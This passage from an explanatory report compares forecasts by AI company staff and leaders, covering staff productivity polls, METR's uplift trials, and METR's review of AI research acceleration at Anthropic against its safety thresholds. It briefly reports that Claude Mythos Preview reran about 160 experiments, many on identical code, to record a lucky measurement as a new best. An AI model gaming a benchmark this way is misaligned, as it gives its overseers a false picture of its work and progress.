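The respondents also differed, since Sacher and colleagues polled employees in every department of Anthropic, while Karger and colleagues recruited AI professionals from several companies. If Anthropic attracts unusually optimistic people, its staff would expect more of AI than the industry as a whole does. Timing matters too, because the Chicago Fed's paper came out five months before Anthropic's poll, and models improved a great deal in between. When Morning Consult put the same questions to 7,613 Americans in September 2026, 44% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% about a month earlier. The growth rate implied by their answers rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%.

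The answers from Anthropic's staff imply a growth rate of 17.1%, which might surprise many of them. The best way to find out how much the method matters would be to ask them to name a growth rate themselves.

The two papers also seem to give conflicting explanations for why people's forecasts differ. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong among employees and the public. They concluded that the two groups disagree about AI's capabilities rather than about how the job market works. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and much less about how soon it will exist.

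Both findings can be right, because the first is about the difference between two groups and the second is about individual experts. Karger and colleagues found far more disagreement within their groups than between them. This is a reason to compare the full spread of leaders' and staff's answers, since the two averages could be close even if individual employees disagreed strongly with their leaders.

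### Company staff on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the monthly project described earlier, comes closer to comparing staff with leaders. Its members include important technical staff at the companies developing the most advanced models. In its first results, from November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists differed only slightly, and that the differences were rarely statistically significant.

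Murphy and colleagues also found that the median expert expected much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. They asked panel members how likely the panel was to decide in 2030 that the world most resembled a rapid scenario, which roughly matched some of those predictions. The average answer was 23%, compared with 28% for a slow scenario in which AI improves little from its 2025 level.

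If the industry members did answer like everyone else, their forecasts were closer to those of outside experts than to those of their own industry's leaders. That would be direct evidence of a gap, but the industry group is only part of a panel of 339, and in a group that small a real difference from the other experts could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The leaders also never answered the panel's questions. Murphy and colleagues took the leaders' views from public statements, which may have been about the earliest plausible date or about a less demanding kind of AI than the rapid scenario, which includes progress in robotics.

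The panel's median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of US working hours by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected it to be able to do 75% of theirs. Both forecasts could easily be right, because the experts were predicting how much people across the country would use AI, while the staff were predicting what AI could do in their own jobs.

AI has already outpaced some of the panel's forecasts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI has since helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert also expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the even harder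 fourth tier. If company staff on the panel shared the typical view, they too underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics.

### A staff poll from 2023

Some smaller companies have also published their employees' forecasts. In April 2023 Conjecture, a company working on AI safety, polled its staff and received 23 replies from across its teams. Eighteen people estimated when AGI would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. Most answered either 2030 or 2035.

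Conjecture thought the Metaculus forecast at the time, 2031, had probably influenced those dates. Each of the 18 respondents also gave a date by which they were 75% sure AGI would exist. These dates ranged from 2029 to 2300.

One reader thought outsiders should learn almost nothing from the survey of Conjecture's staff, because Connor Leahy had founded the company in the belief that AGI was coming soon and it would attract people who agreed. The reader wrote that the same forecasts from Facebook's AI staff would have been much stronger evidence.

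This objection also applies to Anthropic. Anyone who joined after March 2025 could have read the company's forecast before applying, and people who found it absurd may have taken jobs elsewhere. Staff who now agree with their leaders may have done so before they saw an unreleased model.

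## Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work

Researchers can't yet check AI company staff's forecasts for 2030, but they can test whether people know how much AI speeds up their work now. The usual measure is uplift, which is a person's output with AI divided by their output without it. If people who use AI all day misjudge their own uplift, then working closely with AI doesn't guarantee an accurate view of even its present effects.

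### METR's trials with software developers

METR, which measures models' time horizons, ran the best-known test in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, from large projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, then compared how long the tasks took with and without it.

The developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) later described this gap between belief and result as an average overestimate of 40 percentage points.

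The developers thought AI had sped up work they had just done, when it had actually slowed them down. One likely reason is that developers do each task only once, so they know how long it took with AI but have to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, also blames the developers' inexperience with AI tools. The tools have since improved enormously and no longer slow developers down, but that doesn't make it any easier to imagine working without them.

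METR began a second trial later in 2025. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR thought the trial probably understated the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do some of their work without AI. Others didn't submit the tasks they most wanted to use AI for, which left the trial with a larger share of the tasks on which AI helped least. Such trials may also keep getting more expensive, because doing a task without AI takes more extra effort as the tools improve.

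METR then tried cheaper methods. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher collected 5,305 transcripts of seven METR technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time staff actually spent suggested that AI made the work 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person. The researcher treated these figures as a rough upper limit and thought the true gains were substantially lower. The method covers only tasks that staff chose to give to the AI.

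METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. It asked separately about speed and value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

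Looking back to March 2025, respondents gave a median estimate of 1.3 times for the value added by AI, and they gave a median forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's first trial was under way in March 2025, and the developers in it, who were a different group, were working more slowly with AI.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their answers for it, though they may also have overcorrected or have jobs in which AI helps less. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value of their work.

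Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may have been unusually keen on AI. The survey relied on their own estimates, which the first trial had shown could be badly wrong.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August of that year. On average, they reported using Claude in about 60% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. They recalled using it in 28% of their work 12 months earlier, with a 20% gain in productivity. These averages are approximate because the questionnaire offered ranges such as "20-40%" as answers.

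About half the replies came from people who had seen the survey on internal message channels. Anthropic got the rest by contacting 207 employees directly, 31% of whom answered. People with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to reply, and the answers were not anonymous. Anthropic acknowledged that employees might have exaggerated the benefits of their own company's product.

The number of code changes that each engineer merged per day rose by 67% when the engineering department adopted Claude Code, which is some harder evidence of a gain. But respondents estimated that 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks nobody would otherwise have done, such as convenient extra tools. These tasks made up about 16% of all their work. If an engineer's output rose from 100 units to 150, roughly 24 of the 150 units would be such tasks. If those tasks were worthless, the real gain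 would be 26%. They were presumably worth something, so on these figures the gain in value lay between 26% and 50%.

Developers in METR's trial lost time when they used AI in large codebases that they knew well but the AI lacked background knowledge about. Anthropic knew about the trial and argued that its staff had learned to avoid this problem, and its engineers said they did such work themselves. This is plausible, but the engineers were judging their own choices, and some reported spending much more time on tasks when they used Claude because they had to clean up its code.

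Later estimates were much higher. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 along with the results of a poll of 16 technical staff about the model. Their median estimate was a 100% gain, or twice as much output, and individual answers ranged from 30% to 700%. At about the same time, Amodei estimated that coding models sped up the company's overall progress by only 15% to 20%. The two estimates are compatible, because doubling engineers' output does not by itself double a company's progress. Still, Amodei's lower figure is a reason not to assume that the chief executive always gives the more optimistic estimate.

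In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI. The question was better than the one from 2025 because it asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded most of the convenient extra tools. Anthropic still discounted the answers somewhat, because many respondents might not have considered the question carefully and METR had found that developers can overestimate their gains.

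### The dispute over the fourfold estimate

Greenblatt objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "four times" meant. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026, he proposed a strict definition. By this definition, the uplift is fourfold if Anthropic would be equally happy with its present situation or with one in which its technical employees had no AI but got four hours of work out of every hour, including in meetings and while thinking or writing.

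He then calculated how much that would speed up AI progress. He assumed that progress in AI research depends on both labour and the computing power available for experiments, and that speeding up labour *L* times speeds up research *L*^0.55 times. With *L* = 4, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. But he attributed only two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which faster employees don't directly speed up. Overall, AI progress would therefore go ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75, times as fast as usual.

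If Greenblatt came to believe this, he would shorten his median forecast for AI that fully automates coding from four years to about 1.3, and for AI that matches people at AI research as a whole from five years to 2.5. Most of the change would come from concluding that AI was already more capable than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress.

He thought a true fourfold uplift very unlikely. His own guess was about 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering alone, and he believed that estimates from Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail were also closer to 1.5 than to 4. By his formula, an uplift of 1.55 would make AI progress about 18% faster. That is within the range Amodei had shortly before given for the company's overall progress, although Amodei's range was for earlier models.

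Greenblatt was not arguing that progress had been too slow for the fourfold figure to be true. Mythos Preview was above the previous trend on Anthropic's own index of capability, but the company's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributed this to advances by human researchers.

Anthropic had already responded to the concern about faster progress by estimating that AI was less than doubling its overall pace. It took seriously the fourfold uplift its staff reported, but noted that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thought a doubling would require an uplift about ten times larger, or around 40-fold. Greenblatt found this hard to believe, since his formula gives a doubling at an uplift of 5.3. But the formula is uncertain too, and he considered exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible.

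The staff may also have been honestly answering a narrower question about their own output. If AI makes coding many times faster, the project soon has to wait for something else. Anthropic has found, for example, that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. An employee could therefore produce four times as much code and analysis without the team finishing four times as much research. Greenblatt accepted the general point but doubted that it explained most of the gap.

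The novelty of Mythos Preview probably raised the estimates as well. Anthropic's employees first got access to it on 24 February, so those who answered in March had used it for five weeks at most. They would have noticed the tasks that had become faster before the new bottlenecks.

Anthropic saw something similar when it checked early reports from its own staff. In the first weeks, employees working directly with Mythos Preview made several claims that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it had first seemed or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Anthropic followed up only on positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that staff had underrated.

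### From eight times the code to less than three times the research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the measure counts lines of code regardless of quality. In July, Kwa published a model that uses the increase in code to estimate the increase in research output. He stressed that the conclusions were his own and that others at METR disagreed.

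The simplest version needs two numbers. The first, *M*, is how many times as much code a researcher produces with AI as without it. The second, *β*, is the share of working time that the researcher spent on coding before AI. Kwa assumes that research requires both code and other work, such as thinking, planning experiments and writing, and that AI speeds up only the code. The uplift is then

*U* = *M*^*β*

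If a researcher produces eight times as much code and coding takes up half of working time, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83. The uplift is well below eight because the other inputs to the research have not increased. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The result depends heavily on this share. At a quarter, the uplift would be 1.7, and at three quarters it would be 4.8.

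Extra code may be nearly useless without more thinking to go with it, so Kwa varied how easily code can substitute for other work. The estimated uplift hardly changed. If code is a poor substitute, researchers should respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must code much faster than before, 23 times as fast in one of Kwa's examples. This frees many hours for other work, and the uplift is still 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers should spend more of their time coding, so they need to be only about five times as fast to produce the same amount, and the uplift is 2.91.

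Kwa thinks three other problems could matter more:

- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Dividing eight by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and an uplift of about 2.1.
- Researchers may produce code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check.
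- People may spend more time coding than is useful because working with AI is fun.

Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, which gave an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate was about 2.5 from coding tools alone, and help with other tasks would raise it. For example, if AI made all non-coding work 1.3 times as productive, the simple formula would give 3.2 instead of 2.83.

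The same formula can test the fourfold estimate. Anthropic polled its researchers in the first quarter of 2026, when its contributors were producing 5.8 times as much code as before, not eight. That implies an uplift of 2.4 from code. To reach four, AI would also have had to make researchers nearly 2.8 times as productive at everything else. This seems unlikely, because Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. On Kwa's assumptions, the typical employee was probably too optimistic. If AI helped only with code, the estimate of four was about 1.7 times too high. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated by a similar factor, about 1.5, but they thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

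| Who made the estimate | Uplift | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, August 2025 | 1.5 (average) | Their own productivity |
| 16 Anthropic technical staff, early 2026 | 2 (median) | Their own productivity with Opus 4.6 |
| 130 Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | About 4 (median) | Their output with Mythos Preview on projects they would have had anyway |
| 349 technical workers, METR's survey, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 (medians) | The value of their own work |
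| Greenblatt, April 2026 | 1.55 | The equivalent of speeding up Anthropic's technical employees at everything they do |
| Kwa, July 2026 | About 2.5 | Anthropic researchers' output, counting only help with code |

The estimates vary partly because of these differences in what people were estimating and partly because the models improved. But Greenblatt and the research staff were both judging Mythos Preview, and the gap between 1.55 and 4 is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

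### Polls on replacing an entry-level researcher

Anthropic has also used small staff polls to help decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. It publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. When it released Opus 4.6, its safety policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Automated tests no longer helped rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold, because it had passed most of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a poll of 16 technical staff.

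| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff polled | 16 | 18 |
| Thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it might after three months' work on the software around it | 3 ("likely") | 4 (a 50% chance) |
| Follow-up | Anthropic contacted all five | None |
| Anthropic's conclusion | Threshold not reached, but hard to rule out | Threshold not reached, with less confidence than for any earlier model |

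The other 11 people in the Opus 4.6 poll thought replacement was unlikely within three months. Several of the five who disagreed gave answers that seemed inconsistent, such as reporting very little uplift from a model they considered good enough to replace a colleague. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that each either had a different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported the result as zero out of 16.

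METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined the company's February 2026 report, found that this was not quite right, because one of the five had never directly answered the question again. METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk, and that they might feel pressure to give a safer answer in conversation. METR had no reason to think this had happened, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Some of the 11 might also have changed their minds, in the other direction, if anyone had asked them.

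The wording was a more serious problem. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", which meant below a 50% chance. If all 16 people had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic would still have reported that none of them thought the model could do the job. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and asked them about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option for chances below 1%.

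The sample of 16 was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said no, up to about one in six of its technical staff could plausibly have held the opposite view. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but largely because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

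Anthropic didn't hold follow-up conversations about Mythos Preview, though it suspected they would have lowered the numbers again. Polls this small can't detect much. Before any follow-up, five people in each poll thought the model could or might soon replace an entry-level researcher, even though Mythos Preview was far more capable than Opus 4.6 and the median estimate of uplift had doubled.

Anthropic later published a fuller survey about Mythos Preview in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that most respondents still did not expect Mythos Preview to fully replace an entry-level researcher. But they gave it close to an even chance of handling week-long tasks with unclear instructions, and better odds on clearly defined ones.

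By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had changed its threshold to AI that could replace all its researchers and research engineers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Its main evidence was now the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the senior official who applies the safety policy, rather than the poll. After talking to employees and observing their work, the officer concluded that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones.

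Anthropic supported this with examples of the model's mistakes. In one, an employee asked Mythos Preview to speed up some code. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many on identical code, to get a lucky measurement it could record as a new best. An entry-level researcher who did this would need close supervision. The examples make the officer's judgement believable, but the company chose them to illustrate a conclusion it had already reached, and outsiders could not see how often the model did better.

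## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and METR's review

In 2026, METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which outsiders can rarely do. The private version put the company closer to one of its own warning thresholds than the public version did. This shows that a company can sound surer in public than it is in private, but not that its leaders and staff disagreed, because both versions were official company documents.

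### A threshold at twice the pace

In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that its models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. METR (2026) objected that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating it completely, and that this could be dangerous too. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model before the next one arrives.

Anthropic's newer threshold covers this danger because it depends on the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the safety policy that took effect in July. Anthropic reaches the threshold, which it calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", when it meets two conditions:

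- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- This is plausibly because AI is automating the research, and not because computing power or other inputs are growing faster.

The words "or expects" mean that Anthropic can cross the threshold because of a forecast, before its progress has doubled. Cotra's summary doesn't specify how soon the company must expect the doubling or how much of it must come from AI, and both omissions had become important by November.

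### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), one of them appeared more powerful than the company's best public model, and Anthropic did not plan to release it. For high-stakes situations, the company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

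Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but not doubling its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It concluded that it had not reached the threshold. But it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. One reason was that its models were approaching the maximum scores on its tests of research tasks, which made the tests less useful.

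METR's review compared Anthropic's public wording with the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the main passages. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

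METR also used figures in the private report to work out how large a speed-up one leading indicator pointed to, and got 1.97. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence accurately described its central estimate of 1.97. But that is only 1.5% below two, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. A reader who knew only that the speed-up was significant and below two could just as easily have imagined 1.3.

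Some well-informed people did expect a figure that low. Greenblatt had forecast that progress would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.) A published estimate of "just below two" would have given them reason to reconsider in August.

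Anthropic could also have published a probability. If it thought an estimate just below two was more likely too high than too low, it must have thought the chance of exceeding two was below 50%. It also called this outcome plausible, which implied that the chance was not tiny. Both 20% and 40% would fit these statements, and either figure would have been more useful to the public than "not yet".

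METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed less about the size of the acceleration than about what Anthropic should conclude from an estimate so close to the threshold.

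### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the review on 5 November alongside its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

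METR's team interviewed about 15 employees and studied staff surveys, headcount, training data and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. It also saw Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would perform. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not use the unreleased models and had not asked to.

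Its main measurement relied on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| What METR considered | How many times faster than before |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, including evidence it could not publish | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
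| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI scores, including other developers' models | 1.4 |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it allows only for errors in each model's score. The result also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. If a model improves from solving 80% of a test to 90%, for example, that may be a small step or a large one, depending on how much harder the newly solved problems are. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

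The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made a lasting increase in its pace of progress more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz explains that with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. METR placed the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones by using the date when most employees could start using them.

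METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, so including them could hide a real acceleration. Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these explanations, so 1.4 remains a serious possibility.

Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so its fastest earlier rate may have been higher than METR's average. That would leave the company further from the threshold than METR estimated. But AI was already helping Anthropic's engineers by August 2025, so METR's baseline may include some progress due to AI.

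The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities overall. METR could not establish how far the gains extended to open-ended work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding more broadly than METR's evidence supports, as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

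### What staff thought was causing it

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this figure was uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

In an interview, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed, so leaders' views can't be compared with a single staff view.

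In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees also estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, research would be only about 3.9 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. AI progress as a whole would be nearly three times as fast, because he attributed a third of it to larger training runs.

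METR's figures also imply that AI alone had not quite doubled the pace of progress. If progress is twice as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's public sentence in August compared the speed of research with and without AI, so METR's central estimate for October does not contradict it, even though the estimate describes newer models. METR criticized the August wording for how much it left out.

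Tadepalli (2026), an outside critic, thinks AI's share of the acceleration is smaller still. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* argues that if AI lets researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. That computing power is separate from what the main training runs use, which METR had ruled out as the cause.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which the speed of research is proportional to

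*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is labour, whether by people or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling only the labour makes research about 1.46 times as fast, and doubling only the computing power makes it about 1.37 times as fast. Doubling both makes it twice as fast. When the two grow together, computing power therefore explains nearly half of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50%.

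This could affect whether Anthropic meets the condition that its faster progress comes from AI rather than other inputs. But if the company bought the extra computing power because AI had made it more useful, one could reasonably credit AI with some of its effect. METR and Tadepalli may largely agree about what happened but disagree about how much of the progress to attribute to AI.

### The evidence METR could not publish

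METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a serious loss because one of METR's most important findings was that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Readers have to take this finding on trust, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

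People with access to the hidden evidence still disagreed about what it showed. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Not everyone on METR's team agreed that the pace had doubled.

Sam McCandlish is an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, and his judgement had been the company's main evidence that Mythos Preview was below the threshold. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, which suggests that he, like the staff METR interviewed, did not have a precise figure for the speedup in mind.

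### Caution or understatement?

Anthropic may simply have been careful with an uncertain number. Its central estimate was below two, it thought the true figure was probably lower, and it said publicly that it had become less confident. If it had announced a doubling on this evidence, it might soon have had to retract the claim, and critics could have accused it of exaggerating its progress before selling shares.

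Anthropic's later conduct also makes deliberate concealment less likely. It gave METR the private version and could have redacted non-public information from the review, but it let METR publish the private wording and the figure of 1.97. In September, Amodei publicly named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. He would be unlikely to do that if he wanted to hide the acceleration.

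But Anthropic allowed METR to publish the figures in November. If the company could safely reveal then that its central estimate was just below two, it could probably have done so in August. Commercial secrecy may explain why Anthropic redacted METR's evidence, but it does not explain why the public report left out that estimate.

The omission also made the company look further from the threshold than it thought it was. In February, Anthropic had counted an employee's missing answer as a "no" in a poll about replacing researchers, which also made the results look more reassuring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that, given the changes Anthropic planned to make to the February report, METR had no remaining complaint about how the report presented the evidence. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to look closely at how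 the company reports its results.

Readers had no way to notice the omission themselves. In August, Mowshowitz praised the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* for disclosing a lot that it did not have to, on the assumption that it was not silently leaving out the worst.

On balance, the public wording was accurate but understated how close Anthropic believed it was to the threshold. The published evidence doesn't show that this was deliberate. The gap also counts against the view that AI companies always exaggerate, because if Anthropic had been inflating its progress to attract investors, its private estimate should have been lower than its public one. But a company may have reasons to sound more cautious in a risk report than in a sales pitch.

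### The filing of 10 November

Anthropic's position changed quickly in the autumn. By late September, in its safety report on a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, it was estimating a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in early November, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold.

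| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the same report | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| Late September | Anthropic's safety report on Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| Early November | Anthropic's share filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
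| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended filing | It has met the threshold |

In the amended filing, Anthropic said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from its current models. Its policy requires only an expectation, so Anthropic crossed its threshold because of a forecast, for which it published no probability or date.

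Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Four days earlier, she had concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The company reached the same conclusion without accepting that its existing models had doubled the pace. This may again have been caution, since misleading statements in a share filing can lead to legal action and a doubling is hard to prove. It also meant Anthropic did not have to revisit what it had written about its July models.

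However, basing the decision on expectations means that Anthropic had arguably already met the threshold in August if it expected future models to push the pace past two. It told the public then that it had not met the threshold, but its central estimate was just below two and its models were still improving. Anthropic has not published its internal forecasts from that summer, which could show what it expected.

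## Leaked staff assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic let METR quote its private report, but companies rarely give outsiders such access. Most of what the public knows about doubts inside AI companies comes from employees who talk to reporters without permission or resign and explain why. In 2024 such accounts described OpenAI's next model as a disappointment, and by late 2026 they described models at both OpenAI and Anthropic as too dangerous to release.

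### Orion and the "wall"

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next major model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion was better at language but did not consistently beat its predecessor at tasks such as programming.

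Employees had had some reason to hope for more. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, says anonymous staff told reporters that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. This was less impressive than it sounds, because finishing the run would only quadruple the computing power spent on the model, whereas outside estimates suggest that OpenAI had used dozens of times as much on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.

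A few days after the report, Altman posted "there is no wall" on X. He gave no date or probability and didn't explain what would count as a wall. The employees had assessed one existing model, while Altman was apparently talking about AI progress in general, so both could be right.

The employees were right about Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had originally intended it to be GPT-5. The model did not show the across-the-board improvement that the name GPT-5 would have implied.

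But AI progress continued, because OpenAI had found another way to improve its models. Orion relied mainly on pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Reasoning models are trained further by trial and error, with rewards for good answers, and they work through a problem step by step before replying. OpenAI had released an early version of the first reasoning model, o1, two months before the Orion report. It was built on an existing model, GPT-4o, so it didn't require better pretraining. When Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath benchmark that November, the leading models solved less than 2% of its problems. Less than two years later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the problems in a harder tier that Epoch had since added.

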